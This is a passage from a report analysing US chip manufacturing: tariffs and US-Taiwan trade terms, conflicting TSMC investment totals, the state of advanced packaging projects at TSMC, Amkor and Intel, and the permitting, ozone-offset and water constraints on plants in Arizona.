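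A Commerce Department review that could end the exemption was due on July 1, but the department had still not published it in late August. In September Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was coming and that companies committed to American manufacturing would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) quotes analysts who doubt that tariffs alone can reshape such a global industry. The article appeared in the state-run *Global Times*, and China has its own reasons for opposing the policy, but the lack of American packaging lines supports the analysts' doubts. After the groundbreaking in Phoenix on December 4, Trump went further and threatened companies without American plants with tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry, though no company owes anything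 because of the threat.

The proposed duties on South Korea fall under a different legal process, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. 안 (2026), in the Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that these duties exclude semiconductors because Section 232 already covers them. HBM should therefore be exempt from the Section 301 duties, though a wider Section 232 tariff could still apply to it.

American policies can also work against each other. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm dropped plans for two memory plants in New York, worth about $45 billion, after SK Hynix could not get US licenses to send more American equipment to its plant in China. The company had expected sales from the Chinese plant to help pay for the American ones. Solidigm gave up the project even though the credit, at 35 percent, could have been worth more than $15 billion.

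### The US-Taiwan terms

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum that links future tariff relief to construction in the United States. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee loans for further investment. BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand* reports that Taipei treats $250 billion as the maximum for the guarantees, while the Commerce Department says "at least" that amount. Taiwan's taxpayers could therefore bear some of the cost of American plants if borrowers failed to repay.

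Focus Taiwan reported that the memorandum set no deadline for the promised investment and that it was unclear whether the total included the $165 billion TSMC had already pledged. NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open* says the US government's notice describes the investments as new. If only new investments count, TSMC's July pledge of $100 billion would count toward the total but its earlier pledges would not. In September Taiwan's economy ministry described another $20 billion of planned investment, on top of an earlier $35 billion, mostly from chip and AI server companies, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026).

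Reports disagree about TSMC's total US investment. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reports that Wei announced a further $100 billion at the December groundbreaking, which would bring the total to $365 billion. But Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026) says the company confirmed that the total was still $265 billion, and EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) found the lower figure in the latest formal statements. Planners should use $265 billion until TSMC publishes a new total.

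The most important part for chipmakers is a duty-free quota. While a Taiwanese company is building an American plant, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. For a plant that makes 20,000 wafers a month, the company could import 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 a month afterward.

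Counting the 20,000 wafers from the finished plant, the company could still supply American customers with 50,000 wafers duty-free. The American plant would provide 40 percent of them, the same percentage Lutnick named as the goal, though he was talking about Taiwan's whole supply chain. Under this formula, a company that finds imports cheaper would gain by prolonging construction, so the United States would need to limit how long construction can last.

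Data center accelerators are exempt from the tariff for now, so the quota will have value for them only if the United States imposes a wider one. In May the United States put part of the memorandum into effect for car parts, wood products and some aircraft components, but Taipei Times (2026) reported that the notice did not grant anything for semiconductors, which were still under review. In June Cheng asked Washington to settle the quotas and exemptions before imposing any wider chip tariff, and said that until then, the later the tariff came, the better, according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026).

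The broader trade agreement, signed in February, has moved slowly too. Shu (2026), in *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains*, reported in July that Taiwan's legislature was still reviewing planned tariff changes for American cars. The unanswered questions about chips are more serious for a packaging company. It makes no processor wafers, so it needs to know whether its plant would earn a quota and whether the United States would measure that quota in wafers, packages or dollars.

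## Choosing who builds the US plants and judging their progress

Intel already does advanced packaging in the United States, and Amkor and TSMC plan to start by the end of 2028. Most accelerator designers would find Amkor or TSMC easier to use because the designers' chips already rely on CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology.

| Route | Technique | Announced capacity | Customers | Production | Main risk |
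|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix | CoWoS and 3D stacking | None | AMD plans to use it | Goal of "before 2029" | Large customers may take all the early capacity |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | CoWoS and InFO, under a 2024 plan | 33,000 square meters of clean room, later 93,000 | TSMC, NVIDIA, Apple | Early 2028 | New lines may take longer than planned to reach volume |
| Intel, Rio Rancho, New Mexico | EMIB and Foveros | None | Mainly Intel itself, which is courting Google and Amazon | Since 2024 at its newest plant | Customers need a new package design, and yields trail TSMC's |

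### TSMC in Phoenix

TSMC's Kevin Zhang said in April that the company would build both CoWoS and 3D stacking capability in Phoenix before 2029, and that this was "still our goal," according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). That is better news for accelerators than the 2025 report that Arizona would get only stacking. But Zhang did not say which would come first, and TSMC could meet the goal in December 2028 while making very few packages.

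If TSMC both makes the processor dies and joins them to the memory, the customer has fewer suppliers to argue with when a package fails its final test. Someone has to pay for the lost dies and memory, and it may be unclear whether a die or the packaging was at fault.

The main risk is a long wait for space. Apple is the Arizona site's first and largest customer, and AMD's Lisa Su expects AMD to be among the first to use its packaging, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). A startup with a small order is unlikely to get space in the first year.

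### Amkor in Peoria

Amkor announced a $2 billion plant in Peoria in November 2023. It later moved to a larger site and raised the budget twice, to $7 billion when it broke ground in October 2025 and to $12 billion in September 2026. Amkor now plans 33,000 square meters of clean room in the first phase and another 60,000 in the second, but has not said how many wafers or packages that space will handle. Floor area is a poor guide to capacity because the campus will also test wafers and add solder bumps to them, and phone chips need different lines from accelerators.

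Some of the space at Amkor's Peoria plant will probably go to phone chips. When TSMC and Amkor signed a memorandum in October 2024, TSMC named both InFO and CoWoS as possible packaging techniques for the plant (TSMC, 2024). Apple, which uses InFO, was the first customer Amkor named for it.

The ten-year agreement of June 2026 is firmer than the memorandum, but Amkor (2026) calls it a "collaboration framework" for TSMC to buy packaging and testing. The companies announced no minimum order, technique or start date, so the amount of business could be very large or small.

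NVIDIA's advance payment is better evidence of demand. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* that NVIDIA agreed in July to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand packaging and testing in Arizona. That is an eighth of the planned cost of the whole campus, and a customer is unlikely to pay so much in advance unless it expects to use the plant.

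But this also leaves less room for other customers. Amkor says that customer commitments already exceed the space in the first phase, so a designer that approaches it now may have to wait for the second. Construction of that phase should start in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029. For the first phase, Amkor allowed six to nine months between finishing the building and starting production. If the second phase needs the same interval, that designer would get its first packages in the middle or second half of 2030, more than two years after the date in most headlines.

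### Is early 2028 realistic?

Amkor expects to finish its first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. That seems possible for the first packages but too early for accelerators in volume, because a new line may need 12 to 18 months to reach volume production once its tools work. If the tools are working by the fall of 2027, volume production would begin between the fall of 2028 and the spring of 2029.

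Customers can also check the date against the length of the stress tests. The storage test that TSMC's engineers used for CoWoS-L takes 62 days. To ship qualified accelerators by the end of March 2028, Amkor would have to start an equivalent test by January 29, using packages already built on the new line, and pass on the first attempt. If Amkor has not installed its bonding machines by the fall of 2027, customers can assume that the accelerators will ship after March.

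Amkor has already missed one target. In 2023 it expected the first phase to be ready for production within two to three years, or by November 2026 at the latest. Its current business also shows small warning signs. *What Does Amkor Do?* (Sean, 2026) notes that two programs for side-by-side packages, the family that includes CoWoS, were still waiting to increase production in the fourth quarter of 2026. Amkor also cut its capital spending forecast in October, according to IT-Times' *Amkor Technology im Fokus* (2026). The cut could mean later equipment orders for Arizona or less spending in Asia, so it doesn't prove a delay at Peoria, but it is a reason to ask Amkor about the plant.

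Customers should also ask where the interposers will come from. Amkor lists bumping, wafer testing, assembly and final testing among the campus's capabilities, but not interposer production. If the interposers or their silicon bridges come from Taiwan, a blockade would stop the Peoria lines once they had used up their stock. Interposers cost much less than HBM, so keeping several months' supply in Arizona would be a cheap precaution.

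### Intel in New Mexico

Intel opened Fab 9, its newest packaging plant in Rio Rancho, in January 2024 as part of a $3.5 billion investment in packaging there. Its staff already package complex processors in volume, which puts it years ahead of the Arizona projects in that respect. However, most of these processors are Intel's own, and packaging them does not qualify the plant to package another company's accelerator.

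Intel could also make a chip with 18A, its newest process in production, at its fab in Chandler, Arizona, and package it in New Mexico, avoiding Taiwan for both steps. No other company in the country can offer this combination yet. But the designer would have to commit to Intel's fab process as well as its packaging, and most accelerator designers have invested years of work in TSMC's processes.

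Packaging TSMC dies at Intel is a smaller commitment, though it still requires a new substrate and new qualification, and for now more packages fail. Intel also has large assembly and test plants in Malaysia and Vietnam, so a customer that wants every step done in the United States should specify the location of each step in the contract.

### Other possible builders

TSMC has applied for a state tax break for a possible second site in Brazos County, Texas. The application describes a $22.6 billion project that would make chips at 2 nm or better from 2031 (Downing, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, 2026). The state comptroller has recommended the application, and the local school district has scheduled a hearing for December 10 (KXXV, *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive*, 2026). TSMC says it is still evaluating the investment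 (GeekRadar, *Why a Texas school district has a say*, 2026). A company may apply for a tax break partly to find out how much it would get, so it is too early to count this plant.

SpaceX's planned Terafab, also in Texas, has a budget of $55 billion. The county approved a 35-year property tax exemption for the plant, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures 100% property tax exemption* (Uko, 2026). SpaceX has no record of running a leading-edge fab, and the tax agreement is not evidence that it can run one.

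NVIDIA said in April 2025 that it was working with Amkor and SPIL on packaging and testing in Arizona. SPIL would be a strong addition because it already takes CoWoS overflow in Taiwan. NVIDIA's announcement gave no site, capacity or date for SPIL's work.

### Which route suits which designer

The choice depends mainly on how far along the chip is. A company with a finished CoWoS design and dies already being made in Phoenix should try to reserve capacity at Amkor, and keep its packaging capacity in Taiwan until Amkor has qualified the product. Switching to EMIB-T at that stage could mean changing the top layers of the processor, and the next generation of the chip might be ready before the converted version.

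A company starting a design now, for sale in 2029 or later, can still plan for EMIB-T from the beginning, or ask its engineers what it would cost to keep both options open. Intel's packaging may be the better choice for a smaller designer that has little chance of getting capacity in Arizona ahead of Apple, AMD and NVIDIA.

Whichever route it chooses, a designer that pays in advance should ask for a specific number of good packages per month, at a stated size and yield, with a refund if the plant is late. If the contract promises only "capacity", the designer could get half as many packages when it moves to a larger interposer.

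### Memory, substrates and Samsung's wafers

When SK Hynix announced its HBM packaging plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, in 2024, it planned to start mass production in the second half of 2028. The memory dies will come from South Korea, so the plant would not run for long if shipments from Korea stopped.

Micron is building fabs that could also supply memory dies for HBM. In December 2025 it expected the first wafers from its new fab in Boise, Idaho, in mid-2027. It broke ground on a larger site near Syracuse, New York, in January 2026, with output expected around 2030. Micron has also said that it will bring HBM packaging, the separate step of stacking the dies, to the United States. Until that packaging plant exists, dies from Idaho may have to go to Asia for stacking, as processor dies from Phoenix now do for packaging.

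Substrates are the weakest part of the plan. Absolics, a subsidiary of the South Korean company SKC, finished a small factory in Covington, Georgia, in 2024 to make substrates with a glass core. These bend less than ordinary substrates, but customers were still testing them in 2025. A packaging plant also cannot put one into an existing product without qualifying the package again. Calumet Electronics in Michigan has developed conventional substrates, but its scale suits weapons programs better than data centers. American packaging plants will therefore depend on Japan and Taiwan for substrates when they open, and Japan is the safer choice for a plant meant to keep running during a blockade of Taiwan.

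Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, could become a second source of advanced wafers. Samsung announced the fab in 2021 and planned to start production in the second half of 2024, but then struggled to find customers. By the time Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025, Samsung was aiming to start operations in 2026. The contract gives Samsung a reason to finish the fab, but it does little for NVIDIA or AMD unless they redesign their chips for Samsung's process.

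Samsung's preliminary agreement with the Commerce Department in April 2024 also included an advanced packaging plant at Taylor, for HBM and for side-by-side dies, but the final agreement that December left it out. So a fab can go ahead after its packaging plant is dropped, and someone reading the press release about the fab would hardly notice the change.

### A ladder of milestones

Announcements about chip plants mix very different kinds of progress. It helps to sort them by how much the company has done and what could still go wrong:

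| Milestone | Evidence to look for | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A public statement with a total or a list of plants | The company changes the plan or never schedules it |
| Board approval | Directors authorize a specific sum | Managers spend it more slowly than planned |
| Permit | Officials approve a specific building on a specific site | The company waits for orders before building |
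| Groundbreaking | Contractors are working after the ceremony | The company finishes an empty building, or stops |
| Tools installed | Machines are in place and running test wafers or packages | Yield stays low |
| Customer qualification | A named customer approves a named product | The customer orders little, or memory doesn't arrive |
| Volume output | The plant ships a stated number of good units each month | Orders fall or another input runs short |

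The order can vary. A company may get permits before its board approves the full budget, and a customer can pay in advance at any point. Qualification applies to one product at a time. GeekRadar reports that AMD has validated its fifth-generation EPYC server processors in Phoenix. That is progress for the fab, but these are general-purpose processors, and AMD would have to qualify an accelerator separately.

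Installing the tools is usually the most expensive step. In TSMC's Texas filing, tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the $22.6 billion, or 62 percent, and most of that spending falls in 2030. A company could therefore hold a ceremony, put up the building and still have committed well under half the money.

Groundbreakings in late 2026 are weaker evidence of commitment, because the tax credit's deadline gives a company that is unsure about a plant good reason to start construction anyway. A company is unlikely to break ground with no intention of building, since the rules require it to continue the project, but it can build slowly.

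Intel's Ohio project shows how long a plant can remain at this stage. Intel broke ground there in September 2022 and expected production in 2025. In February 2025 it postponed the start of operations to 2030 or 2031.

### Why $265 billion and $365 billion measure the same milestone

The $365 billion total came from President Trump, who gave it at the Phoenix groundbreaking after Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion. TSMC later said Wei meant the $100 billion he had announced in July, which was already part of the company's $265 billion total, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). If so, Trump counted it twice. A White House official repeated the $365 billion figure when Reuters asked about the difference, and the White House used it in a press release the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion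 in Arizona* (2026).

TSMC's figure is better because TSMC would spend the money. It also matches the government's earlier total. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) added two pledges of $100 billion to an original $65 billion, for a total of $265 billion.

But both totals are pledges, and neither says how many chips the plants will make. The history of the Arizona project makes this clear:

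| Date | TSMC's planned total | Arizona fabs in volume production |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | 0 |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | 0 |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | 0 |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | 1 |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | 1 |
| December 2026 | $265 billion (White House: $365 billion) | 1 |

Since April 2024, the planned total has quadrupled and one fab has started volume production. A fab takes years to build, so the newer pledges could not have produced anything yet, and the gap isn't a sign of bad faith. But anyone who followed only the totals would badly overestimate what Arizona can make.

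TSMC used to announce planned capacity along with planned spending. In 2020 it planned 20,000 wafers a month for $12 billion, or $600,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. In December 2022 it planned two fabs making more than 600,000 wafers a year (50,000 a month) for $40 billion, or about $800,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. At the 2022 rate, $265 billion would buy capacity for about 330,000 wafers a month, and the disputed $100 billion would add another 125,000. Actual capacity would be much lower, since newer processes need more equipment per wafer and some of the money will pay for packaging and research.

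It is also unclear how many of the planned plants will make chips and how many will package them. TSMC's earlier plan had six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. The City of Phoenix says the July pledge adds four fabs, which would make ten fabs and two packaging plants. But TSMC says it intends to build several more fabs "as well as advanced packaging fabs," and the Commerce Department mentions only four more manufacturing facilities. All three descriptions fit a total of 12 plants, but a plan with two packaging plants would finish far fewer accelerators than one with four.

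Judging by TSMC's budget, some of the plants may be smaller or open later than people expect. Ten leading-edge fabs at $25 billion to $35 billion each would cost $250 billion to $350 billion, not including packaging equipment.

Another commonly quoted figure is that Arizona will have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2 nm and newer chips once the announced fabs are complete. Wei gave the same percentage in April 2025, when the plan had only six fabs. Either TSMC has expanded its plans for Taiwan just as quickly or the figure is out of date. Either way, without a date or a total, a customer cannot use the percentage to work out how many wafers it could order.

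### TSMC's record, fab by fab

The individual fabs are a better guide than the totals:

| Plant | Process | Earlier targets for volume output | Latest milestone | Current target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | 2024 (set in 2020), 2025 (set in 2023) | Volume output in late 2024 | Reached |
| Second fab | 3 nm | 2026 (set in 2022), 2028 (set in 2024) | Finished building in 2025 | Second half of 2027 |
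| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | End of the decade (set in 2024) | Groundbreaking in April 2025 | End of the decade |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm or newer | None | Site preparation by July 2026 | None |
| Fifth fab | Not specified | None | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 | None |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | None | Groundbreaking by April 2026 | Before 2029 |
| Remaining plants | 2 nm or newer for the fabs | None | Pledge | None |

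TSMC's first US fab has kept to its schedule better than its reputation suggests. The company announced a delay to 2025, partly because it could not find enough skilled workers, but the fab reached volume output in late 2024, the year TSMC had originally promised. The second fab will miss its original date by about a year, though TSMC now expects it to beat the 2028 date it gave in 2024.

The schedule for the second fab is tight. In July Chen reported that TSMC would start moving equipment into it in the fourth quarter of 2026, a quarter later than a 2025 report had suggested. That leaves 7 to 14 months before volume production, depending on the exact dates. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 as the target, at the early end of that range.

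The first fab took much longer. TSMC planned its first equipment ceremony there for December 2022, according to Focus Taiwan, and volume production began about two years later. If the second fab took as long, 3 nm production would begin in late 2028.

TSMC should start 3 nm production in Arizona faster than it did 4 nm, because it now has trained staff in Phoenix, its suppliers know the site, and its engineers have made 3 nm chips in Taiwan for years. But the 4 nm process was also well established when it came to Arizona, so a delay is still possible. A company planning to use Arizona dies for Rubin should keep enough capacity in Taiwan to cover a delay into 2028, though by then it may want to make a newer accelerator.

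Chen gives September 2027 as the date for moving equipment into the third fab. If the fab also needs one to two years after that, it could reach volume production between late 2028 and late 2029, which fits TSMC's target of the end of the decade. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) reported the groundbreaking in May 2025, so even a project on schedule would take more than three years to get from groundbreaking to volume production.

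At a similar pace, the fifth fab would start production in 2030 or later. TSMC expects to use its A14 process in Phoenix eventually but has not given a year. Its 2028 target is for A14 in general, not for Arizona specifically.

### Where the other projects stand

The same milestones put the remaining projects in a very different order from their budgets:

| Project | Furthest milestone by December 2026 | What to watch for next |
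|---|---|---|
| Intel packaging, New Mexico | Volume output, mainly of Intel's own products | An outside customer's accelerator passing qualification |
| Absolics substrates, Georgia | Finished plant, with customers testing samples | A named accelerator that uses them |
| Samsung fab, Taylor | Groundbreaking, with Tesla's contract signed later | Good 2 nm chips shipping to Tesla |
| Micron fab, Boise | Groundbreaking | First wafers in mid-2027 |
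| Amkor phase 1, Peoria | Groundbreaking in October 2025 | Tools installed in the second half of 2027 |
| SK Hynix HBM packaging, Indiana | Groundbreaking in August 2026 | Tools installed before the second half of 2028 |
| Amkor phase 2, Peoria | Pledge, backed by customer commitments | Groundbreaking in late 2027 |
| Micron HBM packaging | Pledge | A site and a date |
| SpaceX Terafab, Texas | Pledge, with a local tax agreement | Tool orders and an experienced manufacturing partner |
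| TSMC fab, Brazos County | Still under evaluation | A decision to build |

Until a plant's tools are in place, it seems sensible to add a year to the first date the company gives. TSMC's first Arizona fab met its original target, but its second is about a year late, Amkor's plant is more than a year late, Samsung's fab in Taylor is about two years late, and Intel's in Ohio is at least five years late. The median delay across these five projects is a little over a year, though the sample is small.

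Revised dates have been more reliable than original ones, at least at TSMC. Its first fab beat its revised date, and the second is on course to do the same. This makes Amkor's date of early 2028 more credible, because it is a revised date, set when Amkor was ready to start building. TSMC's goal for packaging in Phoenix, however, is an original date and could easily slip into 2029 or 2030.

A planner who needs a number can give each project a probability of being in volume production by a certain date and multiply it by the planned capacity. Suppose that three packaging plants are due by the end of 2029. One has its tools and plans 15,000 wafers a month, another is under construction and also plans 15,000, and a company has merely pledged a third with 10,000. With illustrative probabilities of 90, 60 and 20 percent, the expected capacity is:

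15,000 × 0.9 + 15,000 × 0.6 + 10,000 × 0.2 = 24,500 wafers a month

The planner should expect about 60 percent of the 40,000 announced in total. This average does not show a good deal of the risk, because the projects need the same bonding machines, testers and substrates, and in Arizona they will hire from the same pool of technicians. A shortage of any of these could delay all three plants at once, so it would be unwise to rely on one as the backup for another.

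## Getting land, permits, water and power

Before a company can install any tools, it needs an industrial site, permits from several levels of government, and large supplies of water and electricity. The first three fabs on TSMC's Phoenix campus needed more than 600 permits, most of them from the city and the county. That count comes from the *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that runs the CHIPS grant program.

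### The approvals in order

| Approval | Who decides | Time needed | Work that can continue meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and zoning | City council, plus the state for state-owned land | About five months for TSMC, from announcement to rezoning | Design, talks with utilities |
| Federal environmental review, if it applies | The agency giving money or a permit | Months for a short assessment, years for a full one | Privately funded construction, unless it needs the federal permit |
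| Air permit | County air quality department, under federal rules | Often a year or more for a large source | Design and, in some cases, the building's shell |
| Wastewater and stormwater permits | City for sewers, state for stormwater | Depends on the treatment the plant needs | Construction |
| Hazardous materials permits | City fire department | Needed before chemicals arrive | Construction |
| Building permits | City planning department | Issued in stages | Stages the city has already approved |
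| Power and water connections | Electric utility and city | Depends on what they have to build | Nearly everything else |

Zoning comes first because the other applications depend on a particular site. TSMC announced its Arizona project in May 2020, and Phoenix rezoned the site, 1,129 acres of desert, that October. TSMC bought the land in December and started building in April 2021, 11 months after the announcement. The city provided water and sewer lines and a pumping station, and the local utility, Arizona Public Service, moved power lines that crossed the site.

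Later plants on the same campus can start sooner. TSMC was applying for permits for its first Arizona packaging plant in January 2026 and had broken ground by April, according to Phoenix Business Journal. A company with a new site would probably need more than three months to do the same.

### When federal money triggers a review

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before they decide, but it does not forbid harmful projects. A private factory on private land usually needs no review, but a CHIPS grant could count as a major federal action. The agency would then write an environmental assessment and, if it expected significant effects, a much longer environmental impact statement.

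TSMC asked for federal money only for equipment, so it could keep constructing its buildings during the review. NIST published a draft of the review in May 2024, gave the public 30 days to comment, and had to finish the review before paying TSMC anything. The review could not have delayed the start of work on the first fab, because construction began more than a year before Congress passed the CHIPS Act.

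In October 2024 a new law, U.S. Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), exempted CHIPS funding from NEPA if a project met any one of three conditions:

- work on it began by December 31, 2024
- the funding is a loan or loan guarantee
- grants cover no more than 10 percent of the project's estimated cost

The law also exempts such funding from federal historic preservation review. It does not require a full study for many expansions that would at most double the developed area of an existing site.

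TSMC's $6.6 billion grant was 10.2 percent of the $65 billion it planned to spend in 2024, slightly over the limit, but TSMC had started work before the deadline. Amkor started after it. Amkor's award of up to $407 million, which NIST describes as support for a new packaging and test plant, was 20 percent of the original $2 billion budget but less than 6 percent of the $7 billion budget Amkor had when it broke ground. A larger budget could therefore make a project exempt, if officials count the whole campus as one project. NIST says the CHIPS office decides this with each applicant.

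The exemption covers only the funding. A project can still need a NEPA review for another reason, such as a federal permit to fill wetlands. Micron's site near Syracuse contains wetlands, and the company went through a full federal and state review. It had planned to start construction in 2024 but did not break ground until January 2026. On December 2, EPA (2026) finalized a rule on how states review the water quality effects of projects that need certain federal permits. The rule could help at a site like Micron's, but it matters little for a plant that sends its wastewater to city sewers.

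Exempt projects must also still comply with air, water and hazardous waste laws and get all local permits. The exemption will matter less for new projects, because most of the grant money is committed and the investment tax credit does not normally trigger NEPA. A company that chooses private land without wetlands can probably avoid a federal review.

### Building where the air fails the ozone standard

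Phoenix and Peoria are both in Maricopa County, which as of 2025 had missed federal ozone standards for about a decade, according to Axios' *EPA ozone shift spares metro Phoenix costly consequences* (2025). Ozone forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides (NOx), mostly from burning fuel, and volatile organic compounds (VOCs), which include many solvents used in chipmaking. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the current limit at 70 parts per billion in 2015. It ranks areas that miss the limit by how badly they miss it and rates the Phoenix area "moderate."

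In a moderate area, a plant that could emit 100 tons of NOx or VOCs a year is a major source. It needs a stricter permit and must obtain emission offsets, which are lasting cuts in the same pollutant elsewhere in the area. The ratio of cuts to new emissions must be at least 1.15 to 1, according to EPA's April 2026 notice in the Federal Register. The cuts must be real, enforceable and beyond what the law already requires. The company must secure them before it gets the permit, and they must take effect before the plant starts operating.

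In March 2026 EPA decided not to downgrade the area to "serious." That would have lowered the threshold to 50 tons and raised the ratio to 1.2 to 1, according to Trinity Consultants' *Maricopa County Air Quality Department Has Adopted Three New Rules*. The effect on a new plant depends on its size:

| Plant's yearly emissions of NOx or VOCs | Offsets needed if "moderate" | Offsets needed if "serious" |
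|---|---|---|
| 80 tons | None | 96 tons |
| 120 tons | 138 tons | 144 tons |

The change in ratio would have made little difference to the larger plant. The lower threshold would have mattered much more, because it would have brought many medium-sized plants into the system for the first time.

EPA based its decision on evidence that the area would have met the standard by August 2024 without pollution from other countries (EPA, 2026). PEER's *Comments of Public Interest Groups* (2025) had objected that Arizona could still cut ozone locally and that its plan missed a required 15 percent reduction in VOCs in part of the area. Both claims could be true, since foreign pollution may be enough to push the county over the limit even if local cuts would help. Residents breathe the ozone wherever it comes from. Snell & Wilmer's *No “Serious” Upgrade* (2026), from a law firm, warns that EPA could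 still downgrade the area later, so a company planning a plant for the 2030s would be wise to design it to emit less than 50 tons.

TSMC has a minor source permit for its first two fabs, but regulators generally count neighboring plants with the same owner as one source. A campus of ten fabs would be much more likely to cross the threshold for a major source. Fine particles may also become a problem, because EPA tightened its standard for them from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024, and NIST expected Maricopa County to fail it. EPA's first attempt to undo the change failed in court, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026).

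Offsets are scarce in the county, so it adopted Rule 204 in November 2025 to create more. The rule gives credits to companies that retire or replace the engines of off-road diesel machines, according to Trinity Consultants' *Maricopa County Air Quality Rule Changes* (2026). The county's Rule 205 would do the same for fleets of road vehicles. EPA proposed approving Rule 205 in April 2026 but appears not to have made a final decision. If we assume that replacing one truck cuts NOx emissions by half a ton a year, a plant that needed 138 tons of offsets would have to pay to replace 276 trucks. TSMC could afford that, but finding enough suitable trucks and certifying the emission cuts could take a long time.

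### Starting before the air permit arrives

Air permits for major sources often take a year or more, according to Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026). A company may not begin building an "emissions unit," the part of a plant that emits pollution, until it has the permit. In a 1986 memo, EPA interpreted this restriction to cover even structures needed to house the equipment.

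In July 2025 TSMC asked Maricopa County for a narrower interpretation. It explained that it builds a fab in three stages:

1. The core and shell, meaning the foundation, steel frame and outer walls.
2. The mechanical, electrical and piping systems, including the clean room.
3. The connections for the chipmaking tools.

The county consulted EPA, which agreed in September 2025 that the county could let TSMC build the core and shell before the company had a permit (EPA, 2025). TSMC may not lay pipes or foundations for emitting equipment until it has the permit.

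Starting the shell and the permit process together, instead of waiting for the permit before building, saves as much time as the shorter of the two takes. For example, if the permit takes 14 months and the shell takes 10, the company saves 10 months.

TSMC builds at its own risk, because the county can still refuse the permit or require changes that force TSMC to rebuild part of the structure. The county is not allowed to count the money already spent as a reason to approve the plant. Officials may still find an enormous empty building hard to ignore, but most of a plant's cost is usually equipment, which TSMC cannot install until later.

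EPA based its letter on the facts of TSMC's project, so another company should ask the county before relying on the letter. In May, EPA (2026) proposed a national rule that would allow early work on parts that emit nothing, such as certain cement pads, wiring and pipes. EPA does not appear to have finalized the rule.

### How a packaging plant compares with a fab

A packaging plant can need as much clean room as a fab but uses much less water. TSMC is modeling its Arizona fabs as closely as it can on Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan, so Fab 18 is a useful guide to their size. Its first three phases have more than 160,000 square meters of clean room, or about 53,000 each.

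| | One TSMC fab in Phoenix | Amkor's packaging plant in Peoria |
|---|---|---|
| Clean room | About 53,000 square meters, if it matches Fab 18 | 33,000 square meters in the first phase, 93,000 in both, under the current plan (about 70,000 in both under the October 2025 plan) |
| Land | 1,129 acres, originally for three fabs | 171 acres |
| Water per day | 4.8 to 6.8 million gallons, before the recycling plant opens | 0.98 million gallons in the first phase, 1.96 million in both, under the 2024 plan |
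| Average power | 119 megawatts | Perhaps 25 megawatts for the first phase |

The smaller clean room total, more than 750,000 square feet across the two phases, dates from Amkor's groundbreaking, according to the City of Peoria's *Amkor Technology*. Amkor has since enlarged the second phase. The water figures for Amkor come from a report republished by Orion Investment Real Estate and refer to reclaimed water (treated wastewater). Amkor negotiated a larger allocation when it expanded the project in 2025, so the plant will probably use more than the table shows.

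The TSMC power figure is based on NIST's estimate that each fab uses 2.85 gigawatt-hours a day, so ten fabs would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. The Amkor figure is a rough estimate that assumes power use falls in proportion to water use. It could easily be too low, because testing accelerators takes a lot of power and little water. A company planning a packaging plant should give the utility its expected test load early.

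Fabs use acids, solvents and toxic gases, including some that contain arsenic. Packaging plants use solvents, flux, resins and metal-plating solutions, but they don't make transistors, so they need fewer of the most dangerous gases. A plant that also makes interposers uses chemicals more like a fab's, because it etches and plates whole wafers.

Amkor plans to capture some pollutants by spraying water through its exhaust, and to break down organic compounds by heating the rest. The company says its emissions will be 55 percent below legal limits. Neighbors would learn more from a figure in tons, because a legal limit can be high or low.

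NIST expected the plant it agreed to fund to handle about 14,500 wafers and 3.7 million finished units a month, or roughly 255 units per wafer. A wafer yields 7 to 16 large accelerators, so most of the planned units must have been much smaller chips. Local officials should therefore not assume that a large packaging plant will produce mainly AI hardware.

### TSMC's water recycling plant

At full output, the first three Phoenix fabs would take 17.3 million gallons (65 million liters) of city water a day and send 13.8 million gallons to the sewers. TSMC plans to open a recycling plant in 2028 that will let it recycle at least 90 percent of its water. NIST's draft put the figure at 95 percent or more.

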